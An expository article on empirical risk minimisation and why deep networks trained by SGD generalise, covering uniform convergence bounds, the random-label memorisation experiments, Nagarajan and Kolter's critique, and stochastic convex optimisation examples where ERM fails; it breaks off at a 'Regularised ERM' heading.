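# Empirical risk minimisation, simplicity biases and the generalisation of deep networks trained by SGD

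## What empirical risk minimisation says, and what it leaves undecided

In supervised machine learning, a program receives example inputs with their correct outputs, such as photographs labelled with the animal they show, and returns a function that gives an output for any input of the same kind. The goal is for the function to do well on new inputs, which is called generalisation. Deep neural networks are one large family of such functions. Each consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights until the outputs match the examples.

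Today's neural networks commonly have many more weights than training examples. Classical statistics gives reason to expect such flexible models to overfit, which means fitting the chance features of their sample along with the pattern and then predicting badly. Yet large networks often predict well. In a 1995 note, the statistician Leo Breiman asked, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" (quoted in Belkin's *Fit without fear*, 2021). Mingard, Rees and colleagues still found no consensus on the answer in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025).

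### Risk, empirical risk and the rule

Suppose that the examples are pairs (x, y), each an independent draw from one unknown distribution, and that the same distribution supplies the new cases later. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad a prediction is. For classification the simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one; for numerical predictions the squared difference is common. The risk of a function f is its expected loss on a fresh draw:

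R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

With the zero-one loss this is just the probability of a mistake. Nobody can compute it, because the distribution is unknown. The empirical risk, the average loss on the m training examples, is easy to compute:

R̂(f) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) takes a class H of candidate functions, fixed in advance, and returns any function in H with the lowest empirical risk. Fitting a straight line by least squares is an example, where H is the set of linear functions and the loss is the squared difference.

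Empirical risk minimisation doesn't specify which function to choose when several tie for the lowest empirical risk. *Setup; ERM* (Sutherland, 2023), a set of lecture notes, lets the algorithm return any of them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) likewise treats tie-breaking as part of optimisation, the process of carrying out the rule, rather than part of the rule itself. This hardly matters when fitting a straight line to a hundred scattered points, because the best line is normally unique, but for a large network almost everything of interest concerns differences among the tied functions.

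### When low empirical risk is enough

Low empirical risk is worth having only if low risk comes with it. The simplest case in which it provably does is a class with finitely many functions, and Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with finite hypothesis classes*, gives the standard proof. Write f̂ for the function that ERM returns and g for the function in H with the lowest risk. Then

R(f̂) − R(g) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R(g)]

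The middle bracket is never positive, because f̂ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. In the last bracket, g does not depend on the sample, so its empirical risk is an average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this average exceeds its mean by at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

The first bracket is harder. ERM picked f̂ for doing well on exactly these examples, so the losses of f̂ on them are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The way round is to demand more, namely that no function in H at all has an empirical risk far below its risk. For each single function Hoeffding's inequality does apply. The union bound then joins the pieces: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Allow each of the |H| functions a failure probability of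 δ/(|H| + 1), and allow the last bracket the same. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) − R(g) ≤ √( (2/m) · ln((|H| + 1)/δ) )

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so the number of examples needed grows slowly as the class gets larger. With 500 functions, about 1,850 examples are enough to bring ERM within 10 percentage points of the best function in the class, at 95% confidence. With 500,000 functions, about 3,200 are enough.

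If the returned function makes no mistakes on the sample, a shorter argument gives a sharper result. A function with risk above ε gets m independent examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). Summing over the class, with probability at least 1 − δ every function in H that fits the whole sample has

R(f) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

Every network that runs on a computer belongs to a finite class, since its weights occupy a finite number of bits. Sutherland applies the general bound to a 100-megabyte network, which is one of 2^800,000,000 possible networks. Learning it to within 20 percentage points with 50% probability takes about 28 billion examples. The calculation is loose because it treats two networks that differ slightly in one weight as unrelated, and much of learning theory consists of tighter ways to count.

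Uniform convergence is a guarantee that holds for every function in a class at once, and it extends to infinite classes. In binary classification, a class has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The number of parameters is a poor guide to it. For example, Sterkenburg and colleagues recall that the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

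Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimisation is a companion rule that handles the choice of class. It orders classes by increasing capacity and minimises the empirical risk plus a penalty that rises with the capacity of the smallest class containing the function. It may therefore select a simpler function that nearly fits the data over one that fits perfectly.

Neither rule chooses between functions in the same class that have equal empirical risk. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes ERM as minimising an upper bound on risk, because the bound is the empirical risk plus a term that is the same for every function in the class. Two functions in the class with equal empirical risk therefore have equal bounds, however differently they behave on new data.

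### Stochastic gradient descent and interpolation

In practice people train networks by some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Write θ for the list of weights and f_θ for the function that the network computes with them. Training starts from random weights. In one step the program draws a small batch B of training examples, perhaps 32 of them, and computes the network's outputs and the average loss. It then works out the gradient: for each weight, how fast that average would rise if the weight went up slightly. Every weight then moves a small distance the opposite way:

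θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the average loss on B)

Here η is the learning rate. The next step uses another batch, and training may run for many thousands of steps. The zero-one loss is useless for computing these steps because a slight change in a weight usually changes no predicted label, so the gradient is zero. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute such as the cross-entropy, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the right label.

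ERM is a rule about functions, and the parameter-function map links those functions to the weights that SGD changes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses this term for the map that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Many settings give the same function.

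An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights, or the function it computes, that fits every training example. Large networks routinely reach such solutions. Belkin notes that when a network has more weights than examples, these solutions typically form continuous surfaces in the space of weights, because each example imposes only about one condition and leaves the weights free to vary in many directions. Only some of the solutions on these surfaces predict well. Belkin adds that good prediction does not require interpolation, and practitioners often stop training early. But the success of the functions that do interpolate needs an explanation, because all interpolating functions have the same, lowest possible, empirical risk.

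### An example with seven bits

A small example shows how large the tie is. Suppose each input is a string of seven bits, such as 0110100, and each output is one bit. There are 2^7 = 128 inputs, so a function is a table of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 such tables, about 3 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues used this setting because it is small enough to study directly, and Mingard and colleagues later used it too.

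Suppose the training examples give a target function's values on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs, and the other 64 inputs are held out for testing. A function fits the examples if it agrees with the target on the 64 training inputs. Its values on the other 64 can be anything, so 2^64 functions (about 1.8 × 10^19) fit the examples with zero empirical risk. If H is the class of all Boolean functions on seven bits, ERM can select any of them.

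On any one hidden input, exactly half of these functions give the right answer, because each has a partner that differs from it only on that input. Their average accuracy on the hidden inputs is therefore exactly 50%. The number of right answers is distributed like the number of heads in 64 tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4. Only about 4 in 100,000 functions reach 75% accuracy, which requires 48 right answers, four standard deviations above the mean. About 83 million of the 1.8 × 10^19 functions, or roughly 5 in a trillion, get 58 or more right, and only one gets all 64 right.

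A learner that picked uniformly among the functions that fit would therefore do no better than guessing, as Mingard and colleagues show for what they call an unbiased learner. The networks they trained to zero error on 64 examples did far better when the target was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. These networks had ten layers of 40 units, enough to express all 2^128 functions, so their good results on simple targets cannot come from an inability to represent functions that fit the examples but generalise badly.

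If we treat the 64 examples as independent draws, the zero-error bound with |H| = 2^128 and 95% confidence puts the error rate below 1.43, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. If the class instead contains only sixteen functions (the two constants, the seven that copy one input bit, and the seven that reverse one), then at the same confidence a member that fits all 64 examples has an error rate below about 9%.

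The 9% bound depends only on the number of functions in the class, not on their simplicity. Sixteen tables filled in by coin tosses before anyone saw the data would have the same bound if one of them fitted the data, though none is likely to fit any target of interest. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical guarantee applies to the class as a whole, whether or not its individual members are simple.

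### Inductive bias and priors over functions

Something other than fit to the training data has to determine which hypothesis is chosen, and this is called inductive bias. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) follows the usual definition, which is any basis for choosing one hypothesis over another apart from consistency with the training examples. A bias may restrict the class, as with the sixteen functions, or rank functions within a class that stays large. In *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) distinguish inductive bias from regularisation, which in their usage gives up some fit to the training data. For them, an inductive bias does not change the outputs on the training data and determines only the outputs on other inputs.

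No bias is good for every target. According to *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions*, any learning algorithm has an error of 0.5 on unseen inputs when averaged over all Boolean functions as targets. The proof again pairs each target with another that agrees with it on the training examples but differs on the test input. Networks therefore do well on some targets at the expense of others, so an explanation of their success has to involve the data as well as the learner.

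One way to state a ranking exactly is as a prior over functions, which gives each function f a probability P(f) before any data arrive. For a network, a natural choice for P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f. If a function must fit all the examples, Bayes' rule then sets the probability of every function that misses one to zero and scales up the rest by the same factor, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior.

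In the seven-bit case, a prior that is equal for all 2^128 functions leaves the 2^64 that fit the examples equally probable, which gives the coin-tossing learner. A different prior could divide half of the probability equally among the sixteen simple functions and spread the other half evenly over all 2^128. If the target is "copy the third bit", it starts with a probability of about 1/32. The 64 examples will almost certainly rule out the other fifteen simple functions, and they reduce the evenly spread half to a total of 2^−65. After rescaling, the target has all but about one part in 2^60 of the probability, although all 2^64 functions that fit the examples still have some. If none of the sixteen simple functions matches the target on the examples, the same learner again guesses at random on unseen inputs.

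### Kolmogorov complexity

Those sixteen functions were simple by inspection. A general theory needs a measure, and the one that recurs most often in this field is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at separately in the 1960s. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print s and stop:

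K(s) = min { length(p) : U(p) = s }

A Boolean function of seven bits can be written as a table of 128 bits, one for each possible input. Some tables can be generated by a short program, such as the table of all zeros or the one that copies the third input bit. Most tables have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. There are 2^128 tables but fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can have a program that short. Simple functions are therefore rare, and a learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit its training data will almost never pick a simple one.

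The definition of K(s) depends on the reference machine U. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes K(s) by at most the length of the translator, whatever s is. That constant is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but for a table of 128 bits it may be larger than the complexities being measured. A machine built for the purpose could even print any chosen table from a one-bit program. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore object to talk of "the simplest" function that fits, since a hypothesis that is short under one encoding can be long under another.

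No program can compute K either. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a billion bits. But that program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

One can always find an upper bound on K. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so their combined length is at least K. A better compressor may lower this bound. Experiments on networks use such estimates in place of K. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. It scores a string by how much of it repeats earlier material. They also tried several other measures, which correlate with it but don't agree exactly, and they leave open which measure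 best captures the regularities of real data.

### What selects among the functions that fit?

Mingard and colleagues distinguish two questions that are easily confused. Practitioners mostly want to know how to make a network that already generalises do somewhat better, by adjusting the learning rate, the batch size or the architecture. The more basic question is why a network that could compute almost any function generalises at all. For the seven-bit network, the question is why training finds one of the few functions that also get the hidden inputs right, when 2^64 functions are equally good under ERM.

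There are four main answers. The first keeps the classical theory but measures size by description length. Trained networks have short descriptions, and a bound that counts bits of description then guarantees low risk. The second is that gradient descent favours particular interpolating solutions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys the known forms of this implicit bias. The third, which Valle Pérez and colleagues defend, is that the architecture is responsible, because randomly drawn weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones, even before training. The fourth comes from singular learning theory and concerns the geometry of the loss around a solution, where a number called the RLCT measures how much room there is for weights that do nearly as well.

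## Networks that memorise random labels, and the limits of uniform convergence

Classical bounds can explain why a large network generalises only if its class H is small by some measure. In 2016 an experiment with random labels made it very hard to believe that H is small in this sense. H contains an enormous number of functions, but until then it could plausibly have been small by a subtler measure than the number of functions or weights.

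### Two measures of the size of a class

The VC dimension of a function class H is the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. When it is far below the number of training examples m, empirical risk is close to risk for every function in H. If H can label all m training inputs in every possible way, a perfect fit is no evidence of low risk, because whatever the labels had been, some function in H would have fitted them. For neural networks, the VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights.

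Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit coin tosses on the inputs actually in the sample. Give each input xᵢ a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, find the function in H that agrees best with these labels, and average over many rounds of tosses:

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/m) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If h also outputs +1 or −1, each agreement adds 1 to the sum and each disagreement subtracts 1. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because a fixed function matches half the tosses on average. The class of all Boolean functions on seven bits has complexity 1 on any 64 distinct inputs, the highest possible value. The class of sixteen simple functions from the seven-bit example has complexity at most about 0.29.

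A standard theorem turns this number into a guarantee. With the zero-one loss and probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H has

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad(H) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran something close to the coin-toss test on real networks. Most of their runs used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. They trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The networks had between 24 and 35 weights per training image.

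They then trained the same networks on corrupted copies of the data. In some copies they replaced each label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random, varying p from 0 to 1. In others they kept the labels but scrambled the pixels, using either one permutation for all images or a new one for each. In the most extreme copies they replaced the images with Gaussian noise. They used the same SGD settings throughout.

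Training did not stall on fully random labels, even though they contain nothing to learn. The table gives the CIFAR10 results for networks trained without explicit regularisation. All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Guessing gives 10% test accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
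|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly. The networks also fitted random pixels and Gaussian noise, and the loss began to fall sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs of the same kind of thing lie close together, which makes unrelated labels harder to fit.

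In the runs with partly corrupted labels, the networks fitted every training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased. At intermediate levels of corruption, the same network learned the pattern in the correct labels while memorising the random ones. Networks' ability to generalise therefore does not depend on their being unable to memorise.

On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels without any adjustment of the training settings for random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

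Networks can learn something about images even while memorising random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), pre-training on randomly labelled CIFAR10 images sometimes helped networks that were then trained on fresh images with true labels. In other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had specialised in the random task.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the capacity to memorise takes very little. A network with one hidden layer and 2m + d weights can give any m distinct inputs of d numbers each any outputs whatever. Its units are ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The construction has three steps:

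1. Choose a direction along which the m inputs fall at m different positions, and number them in that order.
2. Give hidden unit j a threshold between the positions of inputs j − 1 and j, so that it outputs zero on every earlier input.
3. Set the output weight of unit 1 to make the answer on input 1 right. Then set the weight of unit 2 to correct the answer on input 2, which leaves input 1 undisturbed, and continue to the end.

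For the CIFAR10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments SGD found such weights in ordinary networks without difficulty.

### Switching the regularisers off

Even so, regularisation might confine training to a small, well-behaved part of the class. Zhang and colleagues tested three common techniques. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, data augmentation trains on randomly altered copies of the images, and dropout switches off random units during training.

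On CIFAR10 with true labels, Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay and 85.75% with neither. Accuracy fell much more on ImageNet, from 77.84% with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout to 59.80% with none of them. With augmentation alone, it was 72.95%.

The techniques did not reliably prevent memorisation either. With weight decay, Inception and the larger MLP still fitted all the random CIFAR10 labels, and the smaller MLP fitted 99.21% of them. AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. On ImageNet, Inception with both dropout and weight decay fitted 91.18% of random labels.

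Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap between training and test error. Removing it lowers ImageNet accuracy by 18 points, to 59.80%. That drop matters in practice, so explicit regularisation is unnecessary only in a limited sense. But 59.80% is still about 600 times the accuracy of guessing, and explicit regularisation cannot explain the accuracy that remains without it.

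### Why the bounds become empty

Take a two-class version of the experiment, in which the random labels are coin tosses. If a network fits one random draw of the labels, it would very probably fit another. For nearly every draw, then, some function in H agrees with all m tosses, the maximum in the definition of Rademacher complexity is 1, and so the average is close to 1. Put this into the guarantee for a network with no training errors:

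R(h) ≤ 0 + 1 + (a positive term)

This is true of every function, because no error rate exceeds 1. A class that can give the training inputs any labels has a VC dimension of at least m, so bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous too. A few training runs cannot prove that a network would fit almost every labelling, but the construction with 2m + d weights proves it for wide two-layer networks.

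The argument applies beyond these two measures. Photographs with random labels are independent draws from a distribution in which the label is unrelated to the image. A bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for every distribution, and depends only on the class, the training algorithm and the number of examples, must hold for this distribution too. Inception trained on the random labels has a training error of 0 and a test error of about 90%, so the bound must be at least about 90 percentage points. The same bound applies to Inception trained on the true labels, where the gap was about 14 points.

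The same argument applies to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained network's loss, in the worst case over datasets. This measure does not depend on how the labels relate to the images, so it is the same for the run that generalised and the run that memorised.

Sterkenburg and colleagues give a related argument about noisy data. If some labels are unpredictable, even the best possible classifier has some risk q above zero. An interpolating solution then has zero empirical risk but a true risk of at least q, so no correct bound on the gap between the two can fall below q, however much data there is. They call such bounds vacuous, which seems too strong when q is, say, 2%. Still, uniform convergence was supposed to guarantee that the training error approaches the true error, which cannot happen when a network fits noisy labels perfectly.

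### Bounds that depend on the trained network

Even if SGD reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express, the set of functions it can reach across all possible datasets is still very rich, because the same SGD produced the networks that memorised random labels. But the set it reaches when trained on true labels might be small, and a bound may use whatever distinguishes those networks from the memorising ones.

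*The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, recounts how several groups of theorists took this route after 2016. Their bounds depend on properties of the trained network, typically its layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch an input) and its margins (the right class's score minus the highest other score). Networks trained on true labels tend to have smaller norms and wider margins than networks trained on random ones, so these bounds distinguish between the two.

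Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how such bounds change with the training set size m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. The bounds' numerators contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, which grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance of the weights from their starting point, which grew at least as fast as m^0.4.

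Doubling the data cut the test error by about a quarter but raised the bound by about 60%. This is worse than the bound being too large at any one sample size, because it means the bound does not track generalisation at all. The problem was less severe with larger batches, so it depends on how the network is trained.

### A case where the tightest uniform bound fails

A better choice of norm might repair those particular bounds, so Nagarajan and Kolter asked how tight any uniform bound could be. They considered a collection of training sets with total probability 1 − δ and kept only the functions that the algorithm returns on those sets. They then took the largest difference |R(h) − R̂_S(h)| over every pairing of a remaining function h with a training set S in the collection. The tightest bound is the smallest value that any choice of collection gives. The class cannot shrink further without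 losing functions that the algorithm returns on the chosen training sets.

Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates x₁ that carry a signal and D coordinates x₂ of noise, where D is far larger than m. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is x₁ = 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 32/D, which makes the squared length of x₂ close to 32.

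The classifier predicts the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its weights start at zero, and gradient descent takes one step of size 1 on each example, which gives

w₁ = 2m·u, w₂ = Σ yᵢ · (noise part of example i)

Multiply the classifier's output by the true label, so that a positive number means a right answer. The signal part contributes 2m·u · 2u = 4 on every input. The contribution of the noise part depends on the input:

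- On a new input, the noise is unrelated to anything in w₂. The contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of 32·√(m/D). If D is 1,024 times m, the standard deviation is 1, and the classifier errs on only about 3 inputs in 100,000.
- On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise, which adds about 32. The total is about 36, so the training error is zero.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the same term subtracts about 32. The total is about −28, and the answer is wrong.

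Reversing the noise in every training example therefore gives a second dataset on which the classifier gets every example wrong, although the classifier's risk is close to zero.

A uniform convergence bound may exclude an unlucky fraction δ of datasets, but if δ is at most a quarter, it cannot exclude all the reversed ones. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so a reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original, and a random dataset and its reversed copy both remain with a probability of at least one half. The excluded datasets must also be the same for every function. Some function left in the class therefore has a risk below ε but an empirical risk of 1 on a remaining dataset. The tightest bound is then at least 1 − ε, which is nearly vacuous, even if every function left in the class has a risk of at most ε.

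Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same behaviour in a neural network. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.1, and the points were spread evenly over them in 1,000 dimensions. With training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, test error fell roughly as m^(−0.5), where m is the number of training points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The trained network misclassified all of these points, even when there were some 60,000.

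Plots show that this happens because the decision boundary bulges around each training point, far enough to take in the nearest part of the other sphere, while around fresh points it mostly runs between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that when SGD trains a large network, it typically finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities near the training data. These irregularities hardly affect the risk, because new inputs almost never land in them, but they make any bound that has to hold on every plausible dataset useless.

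### How far the failure reaches

The bound fails because the empirical risk on the reversed dataset is far above the risk, which does no practical harm. Overfitting is the opposite case, where the risk exceeds the empirical risk. The proof does not apply to a one-sided bound, which limits only how far risk can exceed empirical risk. In the linear example, such a bound over the pruned class would be tiny, but only because the pruned functions all have low risk already, which is what the bound was meant to establish.

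Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing techniques bound both directions. They also show that, in their examples, bounds that give each function its own value are nearly vacuous, as are PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern weights drawn at random from a distribution and usually appear in one-sided form. According to *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, later attempts at truly one-sided bounds have had little practical success.

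The proof covers particular examples without explicit regularisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence might still work with weight decay. For the network trained on the spheres, the argument relies on measured errors rather than a derivation of what SGD learns. Neither result shows that uniform convergence fails for image classifiers or language models in general.

In the linear example, setting w₂ to zero leaves a classifier with very few parameters, low risk and a good classical bound. Nagarajan and Kolter show that no uniform bound carries over from this classifier to the original. They suspect that the strong bounds others have proved for compressed or otherwise modified networks hold because the modifications suppress something like w₂.

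None of this contradicts the theorem that a class is learnable only if it has uniform convergence. Learnability requires success on every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability without explaining why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

### Is classical theory dead?

The random-label experiment refutes the explanation that large networks generalise because the class of functions they can express is small. As Sterkenburg and colleagues put it, the classical results cannot be inconsistent with the experiments, since they are mathematics. Their conditions do not hold for these networks. A small class is enough to guarantee generalisation for all distributions, but a learner with a large class may still generalise well on the distributions that arise in practice.

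Bounds that weigh functions individually, such as those based on compressibility, are also consistent with the random-label experiment, because a network that has memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels should need a longer description than one that has learned a pattern.

In 2026 the LessWrong essay described Nagarajan and Kolter's paper as the final nail in the coffin of deep learning theory. The essay uses "deep learning theory" only for attempts to derive generalisation bounds for SGD-trained networks from statistical learning theory. It also draws a more constructive conclusion, that an adequate account of generalisation must depend much more closely on the algorithm and the data than the norm-based bounds do, and must give up on worst-case error over a class. One commenter replied with Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, which defends an approach the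 essay left out, based on a preference for compressible functions.

Theorists who are optimistic about the field now mostly ask a different question. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that networks generalise better than classical approaches can guarantee or explain. They propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict the average course of training rather than provide worst-case guarantees. They still accept the statistical view and think networks probably have an implicit bias towards simple functions, but they say nobody has characterised this bias precisely outside very specific settings. They list as an open problem whether the relevant measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, the norm of the weights or something else.

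*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the same forum, finds their case for some theory stronger than their case for a broad or useful one. The main practical success it concedes is a set of rules for adjusting training settings as networks grow, and it notes that simple toy models or plain experiments can also produce these rules.

A commenter on the review argues that a theory of data is missing. In the commenter's view, theories of the learning process have become sophisticated without explaining today's large models. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner does well on every target, so the commenter concludes that successful generalisation must reflect structure in the data. The reviewer agrees that, because of the random-label result, any theory must refer to what the network is learning, if not to the data itself. But the reviewer replies that the no-free-lunch theorems also imply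 that generalisation depends equally on the learner's inductive bias, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

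## Where SGD and empirical risk minimisation come apart

Up to this point a trained network has counted as an output of ERM whenever it fits its training data. That is fair for the networks that memorised random labels, since they reached a training error at or near zero. But nothing in SGD requires it to reach a minimum. It takes small steps and at some point somebody stops it. Whether SGD is an empirical risk minimiser at all is therefore a real question, and people who say that it isn't may mean any of three things:

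- ERM does not single out SGD's answer, because many functions tie for the lowest empirical risk.
- SGD can generalise without minimising the empirical risk.
- ERM can fail on a problem where SGD succeeds.

The seven-bit example already establishes the tie. To show that SGD can do well without fitting the training data well, or where ERM does badly, theorists need a setting where they can analyse both rules exactly, and they usually choose stochastic convex optimisation.

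### Stochastic convex optimisation

The learner chooses a vector w of d weights, with length at most 1. Each example z comes with a loss f(w, z). R(w) is again the risk, and R̂(w) is the empirical risk on m training examples. The loss must be convex in w, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It must also be Lipschitz, which here means that moving w by a distance r changes the loss by at most r. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so getting stuck in a poor local minimum cannot explain a learner's failure in this setting.

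One-pass SGD starts at w₁ = 0 and uses each training example exactly once:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · g_t

Here g_t is the gradient of the loss on example t. If a step leaves the allowed region, SGD moves to the nearest point inside it. At the end it returns ŵ, the average of the weights it visited. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin's guarantee for this procedure dates from 1983, and the standard proof is short. Let w* be the weights with the lowest risk, and write ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product of two vectors. Each gradient has length at most 1, so

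‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η·⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩ + η²

Example t had no influence on w_t, so on average g_t is the gradient of the risk itself. Convexity then makes the average of ⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩ at least as large as R(w_t) − R(w*). Adding up the m inequalities gives

E[R(ŵ)] − R(w*) ≤ 1/(2ηm) + η/2

The proof of this bound doesn't use the empirical risk. With η = 1/√m, the bound is 1/√m, so after 10,000 examples the expected excess risk is at most 0.01 for any number of weights.

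### Empirical risk minimisers that fail

In binary classification, every learnable problem has uniform convergence, and ERM learns it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) showed in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that in Vapnik's more general setting, which includes stochastic convex optimisation, some problems are learnable even though uniform convergence does not hold and ERM fails. Instead of uniform convergence, they used the condition of stability when one training example is replaced.

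Their convex problems needed exponentially more weights than training examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, gave a simple construction in which the number of weights is only a constant multiple of the number of training examples.

Take a set U of 2^(d/6) vectors of length 1, chosen so that the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. Spaces of high dimension have room for that many. An example is a random subset V of U that includes each vector on the toss of a fair coin, and its loss is

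f(w, V) = max( 1/2, largest ⟨v, w⟩ over v in V )

This is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. At w = 0 every inner product is 0, so the loss on every example is 1/2, its lowest possible value. If w is instead some vector u in U, the loss is ⟨u, u⟩ = 1 when V contains u and 1/2 otherwise. A new example contains u with probability 1/2, so the risk at u is 3/4.

Suppose d = 600, which gives 2^100 vectors, and we draw 90 examples. The chance that all 90 miss a given vector is 2^(−90), so on average 2^10 = 1,024 vectors are missing from the sample. Each of these has an empirical risk of 1/2, the lowest possible, but a true risk of 3/4, and ERM may return any of them. One-pass SGD starts at w = 0, which happens to be optimal, and stays there because the loss is flat at that point. This is an easy case for SGD, but its 1/√m guarantee also covers problems whose optimum lies elsewhere.

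In Feldman's example, w = 0 is also an empirical risk minimiser, and a good one, so the failure could be due to how ties between minimisers are broken. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) gives a problem with a unique empirical risk minimiser that is bad. The construction adds coordinates that encode the sample when the empirical risk is minimised, and a convex term that uses this encoding to move the minimiser towards a vector missing from the sample. The problem has 6m weights, and with probability at least one half, every w whose empirical risk is within about m^(−3/2) of the minimum has a risk well above the best possible.

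With m = 10,000 examples, m^(−3/2) is one millionth, ignoring constant factors. Yet every problem of this kind has some w that generalises and whose empirical risk is within about 1/√m, or 0.01, of the minimum. So the failure to generalise comes from fitting the data too exactly. Nobody knows whether all near-minimisers can fail at accuracies between one millionth and 0.01.

Burla and Livni present their result as a test of Guess and Check, which draws random weights until they fit the training data. Some researchers hold that a typical solution found this way generalises, and that the optimiser therefore contributes little to generalisation. In this convex problem, no sufficiently exact solution generalises, but SGD still learns from a number of examples that doesn't depend on d.

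### Regularised ERM

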